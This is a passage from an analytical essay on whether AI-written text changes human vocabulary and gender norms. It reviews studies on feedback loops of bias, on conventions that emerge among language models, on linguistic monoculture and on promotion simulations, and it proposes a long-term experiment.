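Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 percent below its control in science and technology podcasts and 30 percent below in business ones. Yakura and colleagues suggest that it fell because people had begun to avoid a word known as a sign of AI, and because OpenAI's newer models used it less.

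Both causes give reason to doubt that drift continues unchecked. Readers can come to dislike a style, and developers can train a model out of a habit. But they could do so with "delve" because it is a single conspicuous word that journalists had written about. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common. A tendency to write "despite" in summaries about women would be even harder to avoid, because no single use of it sounds like AI.

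A general resistance to AI style could still protect readers from patterns they can't name. Someone who stops reading at the first stock phrase won't absorb the rest of the text. But developers have good reason to remove the stock phrases that annoy readers, and doing so would leave the less obvious biases in place without the warning signs.

### From wording to judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a bias can pass from people to an AI system and back, using pictures instead of text. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

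Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and it labelled 65 percent of new sets "more sad". Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, seeing the network's answer to each set after giving their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 50 percent of the time. By the last of six blocks, they did so 61 percent of the time. They were not just copying the network, because they answered each set first.

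When the answers came from other people instead of a network, there was no significant change. This was partly because people trained in the same way did not amplify the bias as the network did. The label also had an effect, because people who believed that the network was a person answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time in the last block, so they still learned its bias, but more slowly.

The network amplified the bias because the training answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the same bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it classified every set of faces as sad. If the faces don't help to predict the answer, the best guess is always the more common one, so the network always gives the answer that had a small majority in training. A language model that chooses words in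 proportion to how often it has seen them would not amplify a pattern this way, but one tuned to give the most typical answer might.

The experiment most relevant to social stereotypes used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced a White man 85 percent of the time. People chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, saw a series of these images for 1.5 seconds each, and then chose again. The share who picked the White man rose from 32 to 38 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28 to 27 percent.

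The 6-point change is more relevant to norms than the podcast results because it concerns people rather than synonyms, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The images were labelled as financial managers and the question came straight afterwards, so some participants may have guessed the study's purpose or answered with what they had just seen. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effect lasts.

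They describe their results as a feedback loop, but the experiment covers only one cycle. They did not train a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced. In the simple model, that second step determines whether the drift stops or continues.

The same mechanism can spread accuracy. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their average bias towards the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they picked up less than a tenth of its bias in 30 rounds. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equal.

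### A changed word is not a changed norm

A social norm about a group includes what people think is typical of its members, what they expect others to think, and what they approve of. Someone can start saying "meticulous" without changing any of these. The evidence becomes thinner as the change becomes more important:

| Change | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | More people say "meticulous" | Podcasts over several years, and an experiment |
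| A view on an issue | More people favour standardised testing | Short experiments with slanted autocomplete |
| What seems typical | More people picture a White man as a financial manager | One short experiment with images, and a follow-up |
| What people approve of | More people object to an assertive woman | None of these studies measured it |

Wording can affect what seems typical. If most descriptions of women stress their warmth, a reader may well conclude that most women are warm, and an employer may then be surprised by a woman who isn't. But people also learn about women from the women they know. They have much less to check a model's descriptions against when they rarely meet the people described, so AI-generated text may change norms about small or distant groups more easily. None of the experiments tested this.

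### Biases that arise between models

Models increasingly exchange text with other models, so a pattern could become established without any person adopting it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. They made 24 copies of a model, paired them at random, and had both members of each pair choose a letter at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but no information about the rest of the group.

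Every group settled on a single letter out of ten options. Copies of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models.

Some of the favourites developed even though individual copies showed no clear preference at the start. Given the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first round, which is not significantly different from half. By the third round it chose M 56.3 percent of the time, because its response to two failures depended on which letter it had tried first. It returned to M 85 percent of the time after failing with M and then Q, but returned to Q only 45 percent of the time after failing with Q and then M.

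A test of one copy in its first round would have found no bias. Testing a single model's letters or summaries could likewise miss a bias that appears only when models respond to each other's text, for example when one drafts a reference, another summarises it and a third ranks the candidates.

Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any such copies.

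These results come from a setting very different from the one in which human norms form. The letters had no meaning, the copies earned points for agreeing, and no people took part. Each group contained copies of only one model, while real exchanges would involve several models with different biases. Ashery and colleagues propose further tests on norms about gender and race, and on groups that mix people and models.

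### When models learn from people who learned from models

Common Crawl is a main source of training text, so future models will learn partly from pages that earlier models wrote. Visokay and colleagues measured how many such pages there are but not how training on them affects models. Developers also filter the text and tune the model afterwards, and either step can weaken or strengthen a pattern.

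Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what repeated learning in both directions could do to writing style. "Linguistic monoculture" is their term for a loss of variety across a population of writers. They represent style as a set of probabilities for different features, but a single score is enough to show the main result. In the long run, each writer's style becomes

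(1 − λ) × (the writer's own preferred style) + λ × (the model's style)

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Take two writers who prefer scores of 0 and 1, a model that writes at 2, and λ = 0.5. If the model never changes, the writers end up at 1.0 and 1.5. If it keeps learning equally from both, it moves to 0.5, and they end up at 0.25 and 0.75.

The writers are half a point apart in both cases, compared with one point at the start. So retraining makes them no more alike than a fixed model would, provided the pressure to conform is the same for everyone. It does change where they end up, and here it brings them back to their own average. The model's original score of 2 has no effect on the result.

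A model that learns only from people who keep some preferences of their own will gradually lose its initial slant, which is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about feedback. The drift continues only if something pushes each new model away from the text it learned from, such as the preferences of the people who rate its answers during tuning.

If each new model adds such a push d, the average settles at a distance of λd / (1 − λ) from what people prefer. With d = 0.2, this distance is 0.09 if λ is 0.3, and 1.8 if λ is 0.9. The drift has a limit as long as people keep some attachment to their own style, but the limit is high if that attachment is weak. The limit disappears only if people's preferences shift too, as they do in the most pessimistic case in the earlier table.

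Yakura and colleagues' results suggest that preferences can shift. If ChatGPT changes how people talk even when they aren't using it, human language is no longer entirely independent of the models. That could make ordinary human language less effective at keeping later models from drifting too far, which researchers had hoped it would do.

Personalised models preserve more variety. If two-thirds of what each writer's model learns comes from that writer and one-third from everyone, the two writers in the example end up 0.75 apart instead of 0.5. But a personalised model could also reinforce one person's prejudices, and this would improve its score on a measure of variety.

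Thejaswi and colleagues also explain why people might conform more than is good for the group. A writer considers both the clarity she gains and the voice she loses by sounding like the model. She has less reason to consider that her distinctive style also helps other people's writing stand out. Suppose that, in their formula, the benefit of sounding like the model has a weight of 3, while the loss of one's own style and the value of standing out each have a weight of 1. Each writer then moves two-thirds of the way to the model's style, although moving halfway would be best for the group.

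Thejaswi and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from real writers. Their formulas show what to measure, most importantly how strongly people hold on to their own preferences, but can't predict how far anyone's style will move.

### Small biases that compound through promotions

Repeated bias can do serious harm even if no one's beliefs change. The standard illustration is a 1996 computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich. They gave women in an imaginary company slightly lower performance ratings than men and promoted the highest-rated people, level by level. As a result, men held 65 percent of the highest positions, according to *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of research on women faculty of colour.

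In the simulation, gender explained 1 percent of the variation in ratings. With equal numbers of men and women, that is a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the review's phrase "1% downgrade" makes it sound.

A gap of that size has a larger effect on promotions than on averages, because promotions go to people with unusually high ratings. If a group has equal numbers of men and women and the top tenth is promoted, about 59 percent of those promoted will be men. The next round of promotions starts with more men than women, and the same gap increases men's share again.

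Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) extended the simulation to companies of different sizes in *Simulating Gender Stratification*. Smaller companies tended to have more women near the top, because fewer competitions separate the lowest level from the highest. Biased ratings alone were not enough to reproduce the researchers' target of 17 percent women in the upper levels, where the share stayed higher even when gender explained 5 percent of the variation in ratings. The shares fell much lower when the researchers combined this bias with a division between line and staff jobs, and women were then chief executives in 5 percent of the large companies.

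In the most detailed criticism, *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result depends on decades of ordinary promotion cycles, a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, and a low rate of random departures. The effect was smaller when leaving depended more on performance. Differences in how widely ratings varied within each group could also matter more than differences in their averages. Meldgin and colleagues concluded that developing talent and recognising high performers might help women more than programmes to reduce bias in ratings.

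A model that writes performance reviews or references would meet some of these conditions better than human managers do. Managers differ, so a woman who gets a poor review from one may get a good one from the next, while a model could produce the same small gap in every review. But promotion to the top takes decades, and companies replace their models far more often. The gap would stay constant only if each new model shared the old one's bias. That is possible, but the direction of the bias changed between versions in at least one test of GPT models.

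The wording also has to affect the rating. ChatGPT's 2023 reference letters had a gap in agentic language of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, which looks similar to the gap in the simulation. But an employer also considers a candidate's record and interview, so the gap in the final rating would probably be much smaller.

### Compared with what people wrote before

Human writing was already biased, and models learned most of their stereotypes from people. The d in the simple model should therefore be the difference in bias between a model's text and the human text it replaces. A model that favours men, but less than people do, would move the average towards equality.

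In the students' career plans, for example, the gap in agentic language was 0.117 without AI and 0.032 with a neutrally instructed model. If 30 percent of all plans came from students using such a model and the rest from students working alone, the average gap would fall to 0.7 × 0.117 + 0.3 × 0.032 ≈ 0.09. This calculation is only an illustration, because the smaller gap in the experiment could have been due to chance.

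The remaining objection is that a model's bias is more uniform than the human bias it replaces. Human writers are biased in different ways, so someone who reads several of them can compare. If one model writes for all of them, the writing may be fairer on average but leave readers with no alternatives to compare it to. Polishing text with a model does seem to reduce variety in style, but no one has tested whether it also reduces variety in how people write about men and women.

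### A study that could measure norm change

A convincing study would follow the same people for at least a year and randomly assign which writing assistant, if any, they use. For example, an employer could give some teams an ordinary assistant and others a version adjusted to describe men and women in the same way. A third set would have no assistant until the study ended. Assigning whole teams makes sense because groups share norms and colleagues read each other's writing.

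Every few months, participants would do several tasks without AI:

- write a reference from a fixed list of facts, with a man's name for half the participants and a woman's for the rest
- guess how most of their colleagues would describe that person
- read about an assertive man or woman and say whether they would approve of the behaviour
- choose one of several candidates for a promotion

The first task measures wording, and the others measure expectations, approval and decisions. If only wording changed, the assistants would have affected people's style but not their norms. Testing everyone again six months after the assistants were withdrawn would show whether any change lasts. The study could also include colleagues who never used an assistant, to see whether the change spreads to them.

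The study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

This gives about 390 people per group for a difference of 0.2 and about 4,360 for a difference of 0.06. Members of a team also resemble each other, so each colleague adds less information than a stranger would. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the numbers roughly double, to about 770 and 8,500.

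To test the last step of the argument, the researchers could train copies of a small open model on what each group wrote without AI and have the copies write references for men and women. They could then repeat the process with new participants who use the retrained copies. If the gap grew from one round to the next, that would be direct evidence of a feedback loop. If it levelled off, the result would be more like Thejaswi and colleagues' model, in which people's own preferences limit the drift.

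Researchers could complement the experiment by studying public speech. When a model with a different bias replaces a widely used one, they could apply the podcast method to descriptions of people, for example by tracking how often speakers call a woman "supportive" or a man "driven". They would need to choose the phrases before looking at the recordings. They would also need separate evidence of changing expectations, such as repeated surveys, because a new way of describing women could spread as "delve" did and disappear just as quickly.
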